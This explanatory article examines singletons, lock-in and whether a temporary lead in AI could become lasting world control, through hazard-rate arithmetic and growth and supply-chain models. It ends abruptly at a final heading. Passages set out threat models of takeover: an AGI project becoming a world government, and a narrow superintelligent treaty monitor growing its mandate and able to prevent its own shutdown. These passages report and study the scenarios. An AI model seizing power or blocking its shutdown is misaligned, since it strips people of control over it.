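# Singletons and the stability of AI dominance

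## Gaining power and keeping it

The stability of dominance, a topic in political theory and the study of advanced artificial intelligence, concerns whether an agent with a temporary lead over everyone else can turn it into lasting control. The agent might be a state, an alliance, a company, a small group of people or an AI system. The extreme case is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy. What would have to be true for an agent that is ahead today to be in control in a century?

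AI has made the question more pressing because it might help people build better AI faster. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, considered a world in which only the United States and its allies have enough chips for the most powerful models. He thought it unclear whether such a world would last, but thought it possible that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

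In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) call the bolder form of this view the dominance doctrine. Under this doctrine, AI takes over AI research, so that even a small lead grows until nobody can close it. The leader then uses its AI to build weapons and defences that rivals cannot match, disarms those rivals by threat or force with little loss to itself, and keeps the resulting order in place. Amadori and colleagues add that it is unclear whether the winner could stay stable at home.

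### A lead, a takeover and a hold

Discussions of this kind easily run together being ahead, being able to take control, and being able to hold it.

Leads in AI capability are common and often brief. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one capability index. Among released models, first place on this index passed from one company to another five times between September 2024 and June 2026. Google held first place twice, for 16 days and for 23 days, and neither lead gave it the power to rule others.

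The ability to take control of the world is very rare, and may never have existed. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology or other means that is large enough to make complete world domination possible. How large the lead must be depends on what everyone else has. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry points out that a technology that would have allowed someone to take over the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now.

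Nuclear weapons make a decisive military advantage much harder to gain. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) could give its first owner such an advantage only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation credibly. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani call nuclear deterrence a key check even on states with very powerful technology. A summary of that interview, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, notes that if a first strike destroyed 95% of a Russian or Chinese arsenal, the remaining 5% could still do the attacker vast harm. A separate difficulty, according to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), is that very advanced AI might defeat a rival that has today's AI but fail against one that is only slightly behind.

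The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb from 1945 until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. It did not use this lead to conquer the world, which the interview summary attributes to ethical, political and normative restraint. It is debatable whether the monopoly was ever a decisive strategic advantage, since the United States had few bombs at first.

Some definitions combine gaining power with keeping it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) define a decisive strategic advantage as including the ability "to sustain that position indefinitely". They later consider rivals who believe that an American advantage of this kind would be only temporary, which the definition rules out. That belief is sensible, because a state could be able to disarm every rival this year and still lose its dominance within twenty years. It is better to leave keeping power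 out of the definition and argue for it separately.

An agent has to beat its existing rivals only once to take control, but to keep control it has to hold off rivals nobody has thought of yet, as well as its own officials and heirs, year after year. Being in control helps, because the agent then has the police, the budget and perhaps the factories that a challenger would need.

### Entrenchment and lock-in

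Entrenchment means using power now to make losing it later less likely, for example by rigging elections or making a constitution hard to amend. It can fail quickly. Mary I of England burned Protestants at the stake and ordered everyone to attend Mass. Just a few years later, Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass and executed Catholics, as the philosopher William MacAskill recounts in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025).

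Every ruler so far has depended on people, who might disobey, change their minds or die. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, could end that dependence. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that an institution with AGI could hand all the work it needs for its survival to machines that share its goals, and keep copies of the machines and the goals in many places. They claim that an already dominant institution could then pursue any of a wide variety of goals for at least millions of years.

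Their definition of lock-in has two parts. A feature of the long-run future is locked in at a given time if

- before that time, there is notable uncertainty about how the feature will turn out in the long run, and
- after that time, the uncertainty is significantly smaller, with far fewer possibilities left that have a non-trivial chance.

Under this definition, a lock-in doesn't require a ruler. Human extinction counts as one. The departure of many independent groups into space would also count if it made a single world order permanently impossible.

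Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defined lock-in as key aspects of civilisation's future becoming "almost impossible to change". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reject this definition because it requires deciding who has which options. For example, an AI whose only goal is to enforce a constitution might command every soldier and be able to repeal the constitution tomorrow, but it never will. Whether change is impossible in this case depends on whether one counts an option that its holder will never want to use. A definition based on probabilities avoids the problem. MacAskill makes much the same point about people in power, who could change their views and reshape society but may not do so.

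The words "notable" and "significantly" in the definition are vague, and MacAskill accepts that no sharp line separates lock-in from the ordinary ways in which the past shapes the future. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede that their wording also fails to distinguish a society that rashly decides to freeze itself from a thoughtful one that is unlikely to change its mind but remains willing to.

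Lasting control and lock-in can also occur without each other. A dictator might control the world for a thousand years while what came next remained unpredictable, and a government that lasted only a decade might settle the long-run future by what it did in that time. Much everyday talk of locking things in concerns neither. For example, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) suggests that the United States and its allies may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China, meaning only that they would secure a lead of that size.

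### How long a hold would last

The hazard rate is the chance that a power still standing at the start of a period falls during it. If the yearly hazard is a constant *h*, the chance of lasting *t* years is (1 − *h*)^*t*. At 1% a year, the chance of lasting a century is 0.99^100, or 37%. The half-life, the time by which half of such powers would have fallen, is ln 2 / −ln(1 − *h*), or 69 years at the same 1% hazard.

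| Yearly hazard | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | practically nil | 14 years |
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 years |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 693 years |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 years |

A 1% annual hazard of losing power would feel safe to a ruler who expects to live another thirty years, but the chance of keeping power for a thousand years at that rate is only about one in 23,000. A regime would need an annual hazard of roughly one in 1.4 million to have even odds of lasting a million years. Lasting control therefore requires a hazard that is very low from the start or one that keeps declining.

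Dangers from different sources roughly add up. If foreign rivals, revolts, splits in the ruling group and natural disasters each brought a 0.25% chance of collapse a year, the total would be about 1% a year. A ruler that eliminated three of these dangers would have a 78% chance of lasting a century, but still only an 8% chance of lasting a thousand years.

Uncertainty about a regime's yearly hazard can make its long-term survival much more likely than the average hazard would suggest. Suppose someone thinks the hazard is equally likely to be practically zero or 1%. The average is 0.5%, and a regime with a steady hazard of 0.5% has a 0.7% chance of lasting a thousand years. Yet this person should put the chance at about 50%, nearly all of it from the case in which the hazard is practically zero. Even a modest credence that a regime could be close to invulnerable therefore greatly raises the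 estimated chance that it will last for very long periods.

### The argument for lasting control

The case that a passing advantage could become permanent rests on four premises.

1. The leader's advantage does not close.
2. Watching and suppressing rivals is affordable.
3. The ruling agency stays united and keeps its goals.
4. Nothing from outside overturns it.

Therefore, a temporary edge can become lasting control.

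The argument assumes that the leader's advantage is at some point large enough to take control, and that the leader uses it. The premises can also partly substitute for one another. For example, a ruler that can easily stop everyone else's research doesn't need to make faster progress than they do.

The evidence on whether leads close includes how fast technologies have spread, how long firms have stayed on top, and how far behind the followers in AI are now. Anthropic, which has a stake in the matter, argues that more chips allow more experiments, which yield better algorithms and in time a durable lead, though it denies that the race has a finish line. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes the belief that early advantages in AI become lasting ones, which it calls the Durable Lead Assumption. The United States had about ten times China's AI computing infrastructure, and in 2024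 it drew $109 billion of private AI investment compared with China's $9.3 billion, but no durable gap in capability resulted. Figures from Epoch AI also suggest that leads are short. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average.

These numbers are good evidence about the present but weaker evidence about what will happen once AI does AI research by itself, when the dominance doctrine predicts a break with current trends. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Amadori and colleagues quote, finds such a break plausible at some point, but he lists the leader's ability to stay ahead indefinitely as a separate assumption of the scenario.

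The cost of suppression depends partly on how many watchers, human or machine, are needed per person and how much they cost. We can estimate the figures for human watchers from past police states and those for machines from the price of computing.

For human rulers, the natural evidence on unity and constancy of purpose is how past dictators lost office and what their successors undid. No AI has ever ruled a state, so the evidence for AI rulers has to come from engineering and from experiments on whether AI systems keep their goals as they learn. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call their arguments about storing goals and preventing disruption solid, but they are less certain that AI would take on the intended goals and never drift from them.

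A ruler's exposure to outside threats depends on how much of the world it controls. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years, and Spanish conquistadors with their local allies ended the Aztec empire after about a century. A hegemon, a state far stronger than any other but with independent rivals, still faces that danger. Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021), thinks technology could largely remove death, generational change and natural events as causes of upheaval, but seems least likely to remove competition between societies. He allows, though, that one power might win outright, or that the major powers might divide up space and leave one another alone.

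A world government would face no foreign armies, but natural disasters could still threaten it. Conceivably aliens could too, though Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect no contact with them for billions of years. They cite Ord's estimate that natural disasters have a chance of about 1 in 10,000 per century of ending humanity or civilisation for good. That is one in a million per year, which gives a half-life of nearly 700,000 years. The estimate leaves out smaller disasters that could topple a government without wiping out humanity. However, an institution run by AI, with power sources that do not need the sun, could survive the years of darkness after an asteroid strike, which would starve a human population.

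### What could happen and what would

The conclusion is that a temporary edge *can* become lasting control, which is a claim about feasibility. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say explicitly that they mostly argue for claims of this kind, and their conditions are demanding. They assume that AGI exists and that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself. Aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, but this doesn't imply that anyone will build one.

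MacAskill expects very fast AI progress to leave one country or alliance far more powerful than all others. He thinks it would then probably take measures to protect its position, since people in power have so often tried to keep it. Assessing these claims requires evidence about motives and politics as well as technology. A state may decline to press an advantage, as the United States did when it alone had nuclear weapons.

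Karnofsky uses a general argument that society would become stable, not just that it could, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use a form of it too. If society has a fixed chance each year of entering a state it will not leave, it will eventually enter one. The earlier hazard arithmetic now applies to a future that is still open, so a chance of 0.1% a year becomes 63% within a thousand years. But the chance may not stay fixed. People who feared such an outcome could work to make it less likely every year, although if they succeeded permanently, they would have stabilised something themselves. The stable state also need not have a single ruler. It could be a treaty that no party can break, or a division of space among powers that cannot conquer one another.

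## What a singleton is

A treaty that no party can break might itself count as a singleton. Whether it does depends on the details of the definition, which Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, set out in a short note that appeared in a philosophy journal in 2006. He borrowed the word from set theory, where a singleton is a set with only one member. In his sense, the one member is the agency at the top of the world order, and its powers include

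- stopping anything, inside its borders or beyond them, that threatens its survival or its supremacy, and
- controlling the main features of the area it rules, such as taxes and who holds which territory.

Singletons could look very different, but Bostrom thinks they would all be able to solve global coordination problems. These are situations, such as arms races, in which everyone would do better by acting together but each party has reasons to act alone.

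### The forms it could take

The familiar forms of singleton are a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship. A superintelligent machine would also be a singleton if nothing could threaten it or thwart its plans. LessWrong's *Singleton* entry points out that such a machine could destroy civilisation on coming to power, so it might have no subjects. But a singleton could also contain many different people and groups with conflicting goals, as a liberal state does, and let them vote on its own goals.

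Two of Bostrom's forms have no ruler in the ordinary sense. In one, all sufficiently advanced people or cultures come to hold the same basic values, and Bostrom counts the values and everyone who holds them as one agency. This could work only for some values. If everyone valued their own power above all else, they would have the same values but fight constantly. Even people who wanted the same outcome might disagree about how to reach it. The EA Forum's entry on singletons uses a looser test, requiring only that humanity behave "roughly like a coherent agent". Humanity could meet that test through shared values even if no one had the means to stop a dissenter.

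The other form is a moral code whose followers treat one another better than they treat outsiders. Suppose that a person loses 1 unit by following the code and would gain 4 if everybody treated them well. Following it then leaves a person better off once more than a quarter of the others do so, and self-interest can lead the rest to join. But some people might only pretend to follow the code. If followers could spot only half of the pretenders, a person would be better off following the code than pretending only once more than half of the others followed it. Bostrom therefore requires that monitoring and enforcement be feasible enough. The code must also be detailed enough to steer the whole world towards common goals, so a universal rule against theft wouldn't be a singleton.

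A world government is therefore only one kind of singleton, and some world governments would not qualify. A world parliament with no army could pass laws for everyone but could still be overthrown by a large country that rebelled. Hegemons and most empires are not singletons because they face independent rivals, as Rome faced Parthia, which it never subdued. A monopoly controls a market, but a state can still tax it or break it up, as the United States broke up Standard Oil in 1911.

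### Hard cases

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the United States had no rival of similar strength. In an essay that Amadori and colleagues quote, Amodei hopes that democracies might use AI to bring about an "eternal 1991" in which they keep the upper hand. The United States of the 1990s was a hegemon, not a singleton, so an eternal 1991 would be a very long hegemony. Russia still had thousands of nuclear weapons in that decade, India and Pakistan tested theirs in 1998 against American wishes, and Washington couldn't tax other countries.

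Whether two powers under a treaty enforced by AI form a singleton depends partly on whether either can leave the treaty and who can change it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that AGI could help to monitor arms control agreements and might let countries make binding commitments. If either country can still withdraw, there are two agencies at the top. If they can change the treaty only together, they form a single top agency, like a two-member council that must be unanimous. In a reply to the economist Robin Hanson's *Total Tech Wars* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described a larger example of this kind, an operating system for the galaxy with a master account that opens only to an 80% majority vote of the population. If even both countries together could not change the treaty, they would have created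 a ruler above themselves. To be a singleton, any such arrangement must also be able to restrain all other countries and must cover enough areas of government, which a treaty that dealt only with missiles would not do because it would leave taxes and territory to the states.

Bostrom says that a government of Earth is not a singleton if there are independent space colonies or an alien civilisation within reach. He allows that many singletons could exist in the universe if they were too far apart to affect one another. A government could therefore fail to be a singleton because of aliens it had never detected, or stop being one by letting settlers leave. Taken literally, the rule has the odd result that a self-governing moon base of fifty people who rely on Earth for food would disqualify Earth's government. It seems better to ask whether the government could stop the colony from ever becoming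 a threat. That would be hard even for a colony at the nearest star, because news of a rebellion would take over four years to arrive. In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib imagine a civilisation spread across much of the reachable universe, with layers of federation whose rules get weaker as they cover more planets. It would not be a singleton, because its highest level would have the least power.

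A machine that enforces only a few background rules can be a singleton. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence that guarantees security and does little else, so people hardly notice it. It would still need the ability to do more, because a singleton must be able to control the major features of its domain.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers a superintelligent system with a narrow job, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty. Human institutions keep all other powers, renew its mandate periodically and can suspend or dissolve it. On paper they stand above it, so there is no singleton. But Rost expects pressure for the role to grow:

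- Legislatures that saw the system perform well might hand it more tasks.
- In a crisis, it might exceed its mandate and win approval afterwards.
- Few problems of government have clean boundaries, so it could often find grounds for taking on the next one.

Rost also applies the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea that an agent dominates people if it has an unchecked capacity to interfere with them, even if it never does. A legal right to switch off a machine is a weak check if the machine can prevent the shutdown, so the machine could become a singleton without any change in its written duties.

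### Is a singleton stable by definition?

If a singleton must by definition be able to prevent *any* threat to its existence and supremacy, then one that wants to survive will survive, unless it neglects to use its power. Suppose a world government lasts two hundred years and then falls to a rebellion that it did everything it could to stop. It couldn't prevent the rebellion, so under this definition it was never a singleton. No failure could count as evidence against the stability of singletons. Patell and Guest's definition of a decisive strategic advantage, which includes keeping the advantage indefinitely, has the same defect.

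Nothing has met the definition so far, which raises the question of whether anything could. In their argument about lock-in, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume a "dominant institution" with uncontested military and economic dominance. Goldstein and Salib note that no entity in history has had such dominance.

Bostrom doesn't seem to hold to the strict reading. He writes that a singleton, once formed, "might be perpetually stable", and that this could happen if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent internal challenges. But on the strict reading, a singleton can prevent such challenges by definition. His remarks make more sense on a weaker reading, in which a singleton can deal with the threats that exist or are in sight at the time. How long it can keep doing so is then an open question, and it has a hazard rate like any other regime. It might also choose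 to end. For example, a world republic able to defeat every rebellion could still vote to dissolve itself.

The Technically Exists blog post *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018) raises the opposite worry, that no agency could ever have the first power. It defines an inevitable threat as one that eliminates an agency whatever the agency does, although the agency may be able to delay it. A universal inevitable threat is inevitable for every possible agency. One candidate is the heat death of the universe, after which no usable energy would remain. Another is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and could destroy everything in its path.

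If any universal, inevitable threat exists, nothing satisfies Bostrom's definition as he wrote it. This matters little for politics, because rebels and foreign armies are never threats of this kind. As the post shows, no agency can cause such a threat, since the agency could have avoided it by not acting. Such an event would also end everyone's power at once, so the singleton would cease to exist without first losing its supremacy.

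### The singleton hypothesis

Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He thought this was more likely true than not. The hypothesis has no deadline, and no number of centuries without a singleton could refute it. So its credibility depends on the reasons for it.

One reason to expect a singleton is the historical trend towards larger political units. People went from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and have since added regional alliances and international organisations. Bostrom extends this trend to a single world order. But these alliances and organisations are weak evidence for one decision-maker. Britain was free to leave the European Union and did so in 2020, and the United Nations has grown from 51 members in 1945 to 193, largely because empires broke up. The last step to a single world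 order might also be the hardest, because groups have often united against a common enemy and a union of everybody wouldn't have one.

Bostrom adds that a catastrophe could build support for a singleton, as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. But states kept their own armies even after those wars.

Technology might make central control easier, through better surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control and AI. Bostrom himself notes that cryptography could make control harder as more of life moves online. Goldstein and Salib add that new technology could strengthen citizens against the state, particularly if powerful weapons become cheap. But cheap weapons of mass destruction would also give people a strong reason to want someone watching everybody.

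An agency with a decisive lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) could stop others from catching up. Rendall and colleagues report doubts about this. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's attempts to find every submarine or shoot down every missile, and others expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived.

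Hanson had a different objection, that people can turn any technology into a winner-take-all contest just by expecting others to treat it as one. Yudkowsky replied that whether expectations matter depends on how the technology develops. If progress is smooth, nobody comes to dominate, even if nobody shares their discoveries. If it is fairly steep, a leader that keeps its discoveries secret can outgrow everyone else, but sharing would prevent this, so expectations matter. If there are cliffs, a single discovery could give its owner the option of taking over the world, even after years of sharing. Yudkowsky thought AI development would have cliffs. Hanson answered that such an unusual claim needed a very good argument, and he had not yet seen one. Leads of a few weeks or months, like those between AI companies since 2024, don't suggest a cliff so far, but they don't rule out a later one.

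An agency with the option might also decline to use it, as the United States did in the 1940s. Walker's *Superintelligent takeover*, an article based on Bostrom's later book, warns that a dominant AI might face few of the barriers that held back human leaders.

### Would a singleton be good?

Bostrom argues that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral. A good one could end arms races and prevent a race to colonise space that would burn up its resources. It could also stop evolution from leading to terrible outcomes, and stop a small group with superintelligence from harming everyone else or taking most of the world's wealth. Yudkowsky finds a future without a singleton abhorrent. He thinks agents who could attack each other at any time would waste vast resources on defence, and nobody could rescue minds that a sadist held captive in a distant star system.

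The main argument against a singleton is that if it goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad with it. When a state fails today, its people can emigrate, foreign ideas can get in, and other states can overtake it or intervene. None of this could happen under a singleton, because there would be no outside world. Without competitors it might also stagnate, although a good singleton could deliberately keep a variety of societies within it. Creating one could also be very dangerous. Hanson allowed that people might want a singleton if they could choose what sort, but he was wary of the "total war" that might be required to create it.

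### AGI and world government

In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar argue that the first project to build AGI might become a world government without anyone planning it. Someone has to decide whom the AGI will obey, and the obvious choice is the project's own governing board. If AI then improves itself fast enough, the board soon controls a superintelligence and, unless others quickly check it, has a decisive strategic advantage. It might be able to automate over 99% of the economy, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from developing superintelligence. It would give the power back only if it chose to. At that point, the project would be a singleton in at least the weaker sense.

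The authors say we don't know how fast, sustained or concentrated such an explosion of progress would be. They think a private company is the least likely to end up in this position, because its government could seize it. Other countries might restrain a government project by threatening war or withholding parts of the chip supply chain, but they would have less leverage over a large coalition that included the chipmaking countries.

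If this scenario is a serious possibility, they think it strengthens the case for a project run by a coalition of democracies, on temporary terms, with fixed and weighted votes for each member. Fixed votes would stop a country from gaining power by creating millions of digital citizens. A footnote to the LessWrong version, *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, gives a simple model of the benefit of having several leaders. If each democratic leader has a 20% chance of having authoritarian impulses, and four leaders would have to conspire to make the project autocratic, the chance that all four would want to is 0.2^4, or 0.16%. This assumes the leaders turn authoritarian independently. If there were a 5% chance that something like a war would turn them all at once, the risk would be over thirty times higher.

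The temporary terms have a weakness too, because whoever controls a singleton when its mandate expires can refuse to leave, and by then no outsider can force them out. One reader of the LessWrong version objects that any such government would be an AI takeover. The reader argues that an AI that refused to let anyone overthrow human rule would itself be the ruler, and that humans would remain in charge only if the AI deleted itself after giving them the means to prevent another AGI.

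Goldstein and Salib see no obvious path from AGI to a dominant institution if AGI emerges in liberal democracies. Elections, the separation of powers and individual rights exist partly to prevent such dominance, and the people who benefit from them have little reason to agree to a permanent consolidation of power. Goldstein and Salib also do not see why groups with different values would want an AI to make a bargain between them unbreakable, when contracts and legislation already offer commitments of various strengths.

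This is a good reply to the idea that most of the world's powers would set up such an institution by agreement. It is weaker against MacAskill and Hadshar, whose scenario requires only that a project become too powerful before anyone stops it. A government that seized a dangerous company would then have its AI. Elections and court cases take months or years, so they could restrain the project only if its rise took at least that long, or if the checks were in place before it began.

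## When a lead grows and when it closes

If two economies both grow by 3% a year, the ratio of their sizes stays the same. The larger economy can gain an overwhelming advantage only if it keeps growing faster than all the others.

Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) describes how the country that leads in AI might come to produce over 99% of world output. This would give it a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. Today a country cannot quickly turn its output into more workers, because children take about twenty years to grow up. After AGI, it could build chips and robots to do the work of people, then use their output to build more of them. Davidson expects growth to become superexponential as a result, meaning that the growth rate itself would keep rising. He calls his conclusions tentative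 and notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

### Growth that speeds up

Davidson illustrates the idea with the formula Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's initial output, t is the number of years elapsed and k is a constant. The country's yearly growth rate is k times its current output, so bigger economies grow faster. Suppose k is 0.01 and two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1.

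| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio | Leader's growth rate | Follower's growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2% | 1% |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 | 4% | 1.3% |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 | 10% | 1.7% |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 | 100% | 2% |

Under the formula, the leader's output would become infinite in year 50, so no real economy could follow it all the way. But the argument doesn't require infinite output. Davidson says that output would have to double every couple of years for one country to end up with nearly all of it, and he thinks it could plausibly double within weeks with the best possible technology.

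The follower in the table is always exactly fifty years behind the leader. It reaches an output of 2, the leader's starting output, in year 50, and would reach 4 in year 75 and 10 in year 90. The ratio between their outputs soars only because fifty years of growth multiplies output by more and more. If the leader then hit the limits of technology and stopped growing, the follower would reach the same limits fifty years later and the ratio would fall back to 1. Davidson accepts that followers would catch up in this way, unless the leader had meanwhile taken something they could not copy, such as the resources of space.

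Leads in AI are measured in months, and their value depends on how fast output is growing. If output doubled every two years, the leader would be only 12% richer than a follower four months behind. If output doubled every month, the leader would be sixteen times as rich.

### Trade and supply chains

The formula describes countries that grow alone. Countries that trade grow together, so the relevant size is that of the trading bloc. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If everyone gained AGI at once and the United States stopped trading, the other 75% could form a bloc and outgrow it. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world.

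Davidson thinks this is attainable. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. (The ratio of American output to everyone else's is now 1 to 3, and multiplying it by eight gives 8 to 3, or a 73% share. Multiplying the current 25% share by eight would give more than 100%.) China might pass the threshold instead if superintelligence required a huge industrial build-out. The United States and its allies together are already above it.

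No country makes everything it needs, however. Producing advanced chips requires processes and equipment from many countries, including machines from the Dutch company ASML, and a country that cut itself off would have to reinvent them. Davidson imagines a break in trade that cuts every country's output to a third. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and if its economy later doubled every year or every week, it would soon make up the loss. The leader could also separate gradually, or threaten to separate to get a trade deal that preserved its lead.

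This example depends on everyone losing equally. Suppose the United States had 60% of world output, and a break cut American output to a third but everyone else's only to two-thirds. The American share would drop to 43%, and the rest of the world would pull away instead. A leader could avoid this by building its own supply chain first, but that takes time, and its rivals would see it coming.

### Copying

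Followers can copy technology that the leader had to discover. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades partly by adopting existing technology. In AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. Davidson thinks even OpenAI's announcement of o1, an early model that reasoned at length before answering, helped others reproduce it, because the announcement included a graph of how results improved with more computing. Rivals can also train their models on the answers of any AI that a company sells access to, and take apart any chip or robot they can buy.

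AGI might make copying even easier. American AI companies would have abundant mental labour to sell, and they could earn the most by combining it with the world's workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are in other countries. An American AI might tell workers in a German factory how to build better robots. Those robots would be in Germany, where they could build the next generation. Davidson therefore expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place outside the United States, even if the United States is far ahead in AI. He leaves open whether American firms could own the foreign factories, or could instruct their AIs not to help anyone copy.

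He finds copying the strongest objection to his argument. A large enough leader can overcome the problems of trade and supply chains by accepting a temporary loss, but to prevent copying it must stop its own companies from making profitable sales, year after year, while also keeping out spies and hackers. Each sale makes the United States richer even as it reduces the American share of the future world economy, so nobody involved in the sale has a reason to refuse it. Many Americans would also object to making themselves and the rest of the world poorer to shut out other democracies.

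Davidson concludes that a leader probably could outgrow the world, but only with a well-coordinated effort to prevent copying. He suggests that a small group that had seized power in a coup might make such an effort, using obedient AI to run the government and block sales. He also suggests that the United States and its allies might extend today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

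A single company would have less trouble with copying, since it can decide what to sell, but it would start from a much smaller base. Davidson supposes that a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of physical capital, such as factories and robots, and has nine months before a rival catches up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. The company's capital would have to double every month to overtake that, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson estimated that such capital would double about once a year soon after AGI, which would give the company about $1.7 trillion. He later added that capital might double faster if AI had first greatly improved its own software. He still considers the scenario unlikely, partly because a government would have strong reasons to step in.

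### A majority within the majority

There is also a political objection. If a hundred people each controlled 1% of the economy, 51 of them could trade only with one another and outgrow the other 49. But then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first group.

Davidson replies that groups sometimes accept such risks, as people do when they stage a coup even though it makes later coups more likely. Members of a bloc might also use AI to make promises they could not break. He puts more weight on two other replies. The first is that a bloc united by an ideology such as democracy might not expect any part of it to find an equally strong reason to leave. The second is that if the winner is a single country, its government can stop half the economy from splitting off. The second seems stronger, because allies who agree about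 democracy can still disagree about which of them should lead, particularly once they have no common rival.

### Three gaps that feed one another

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, presents a model that can be used to calculate how fast copying would have to be to cancel a leader's advantage. Davidson doesn't calculate this. RAND uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a regime in which economic feedback makes a leader's advantage over a follower grow by itself, until no policy open to the follower can restore the balance in time to matter.

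The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and AGI that can replace human workers completely. It tracks three gaps between them:

- *x*, the gap in technology, or how good each bloc's AI is
- *z*, the gap in deployment, or how widely each bloc uses AI in its economy
- *h*, the gap in hardware, or how much computing capacity each bloc has to run it

Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio. A gap of 0 means that the blocs are equal, 0.7 means that the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means that it has a hundred times as much. In the simplest case, the income gap *y* is *x* + *z*. Once any initial head start has faded, the gaps change each year as follows:

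- change in *x* = *ax* + β × (the smaller of *z* and *h*)
- change in *z* = ρ*x* + *bz* − τ(*z* − *h*), where the last term applies only if *z* is larger than *h*
- change in *h* = μ*y* + *ch*

The numbers *a*, *b* and *c* give each gap's effect on itself. If *a* is negative, followers copy the leader's technology faster than the leader can use it to get further ahead. If *a* is −0.14, the technology gap would halve in about five years if nothing else affected it. If *a* is positive, better AI helps the leader build still better AI, so the gap adds to its own growth.

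The Greek letters represent the links between the gaps. A bloc that uses AI more widely learns from the experience (β), and a bloc with better AI finds more uses for it (ρ). A richer bloc can buy more hardware (μ), while a shortage of chips, data centres or electricity limits deployment (τ).

### When the gaps grow

If hardware is plentiful, only technology and deployment matter. The gaps then close in the long run if *a* + *b* is negative and *ab* is greater than βρ, and they grow if either condition fails. Sytsma always makes *b* negative, so a positive *a* makes *ab* negative, and the gaps must grow.

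The gaps can also grow when *a* and *b* are both negative, meaning each would close on its own. This happens if βρ is greater than *ab*. Sytsma calls it a development flywheel, in which the leader learns more from its wider use of AI than the follower gains by copying.

If hardware is scarce, the leader can deploy only as much AI as its hardware can run. Growth then depends on a slower loop, in which income buys hardware, hardware allows deployment, deployment improves technology, and technology raises income. When capital adjusts quickly and *a* is negative, the gaps grow if βμ is greater than *a*(*c* + μ). Scarcity can protect a leader as well as restrain it, because a rich leader can buy the hardware it lacks sooner than a poor follower can.

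Sytsma gives four illustrative cases, which come out like this:

| Case | Plentiful hardware: βρ and *ab* | Scarce hardware: βμ and *a*(*c* + μ) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 < 0.0625 | 0.0005 < 0.06 | Gaps close |
| Stable gap | 0.08 > 0.0225 | 0.01 < 0.015 | Gaps close if hardware is scarce |
| Development flywheel | 0.81 > 0.04 | 0.09 > 0.02 | Gaps grow |
| Intelligence explosion | 0.01 > −0.01 | 0.015 > 0.005 | Gaps grow |

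In the flywheel case, *a* and *b* are both −0.2, so the technology and deployment gaps would each halve in about three and a half years if left alone. But β and ρ are both 0.9, so their product, 0.81, is far larger than the product of *a* and *b*, 0.04. This case involves no self-improving AI, and the AI is no more productive than a human worker.

The "stable gap" closes only because hardware is scarce, and would grow if hardware were plentiful. It closes at about 2% a year, a half-life of about 32 years, so it looks stable over the twenty years that Sytsma simulates. A small increase in μ, from 0.05 to 0.065, would make the gap grow instead. On Sytsma's scale, that increase corresponds roughly to spending 6.5% of national output on AI infrastructure rather than 5%.

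### The simulations

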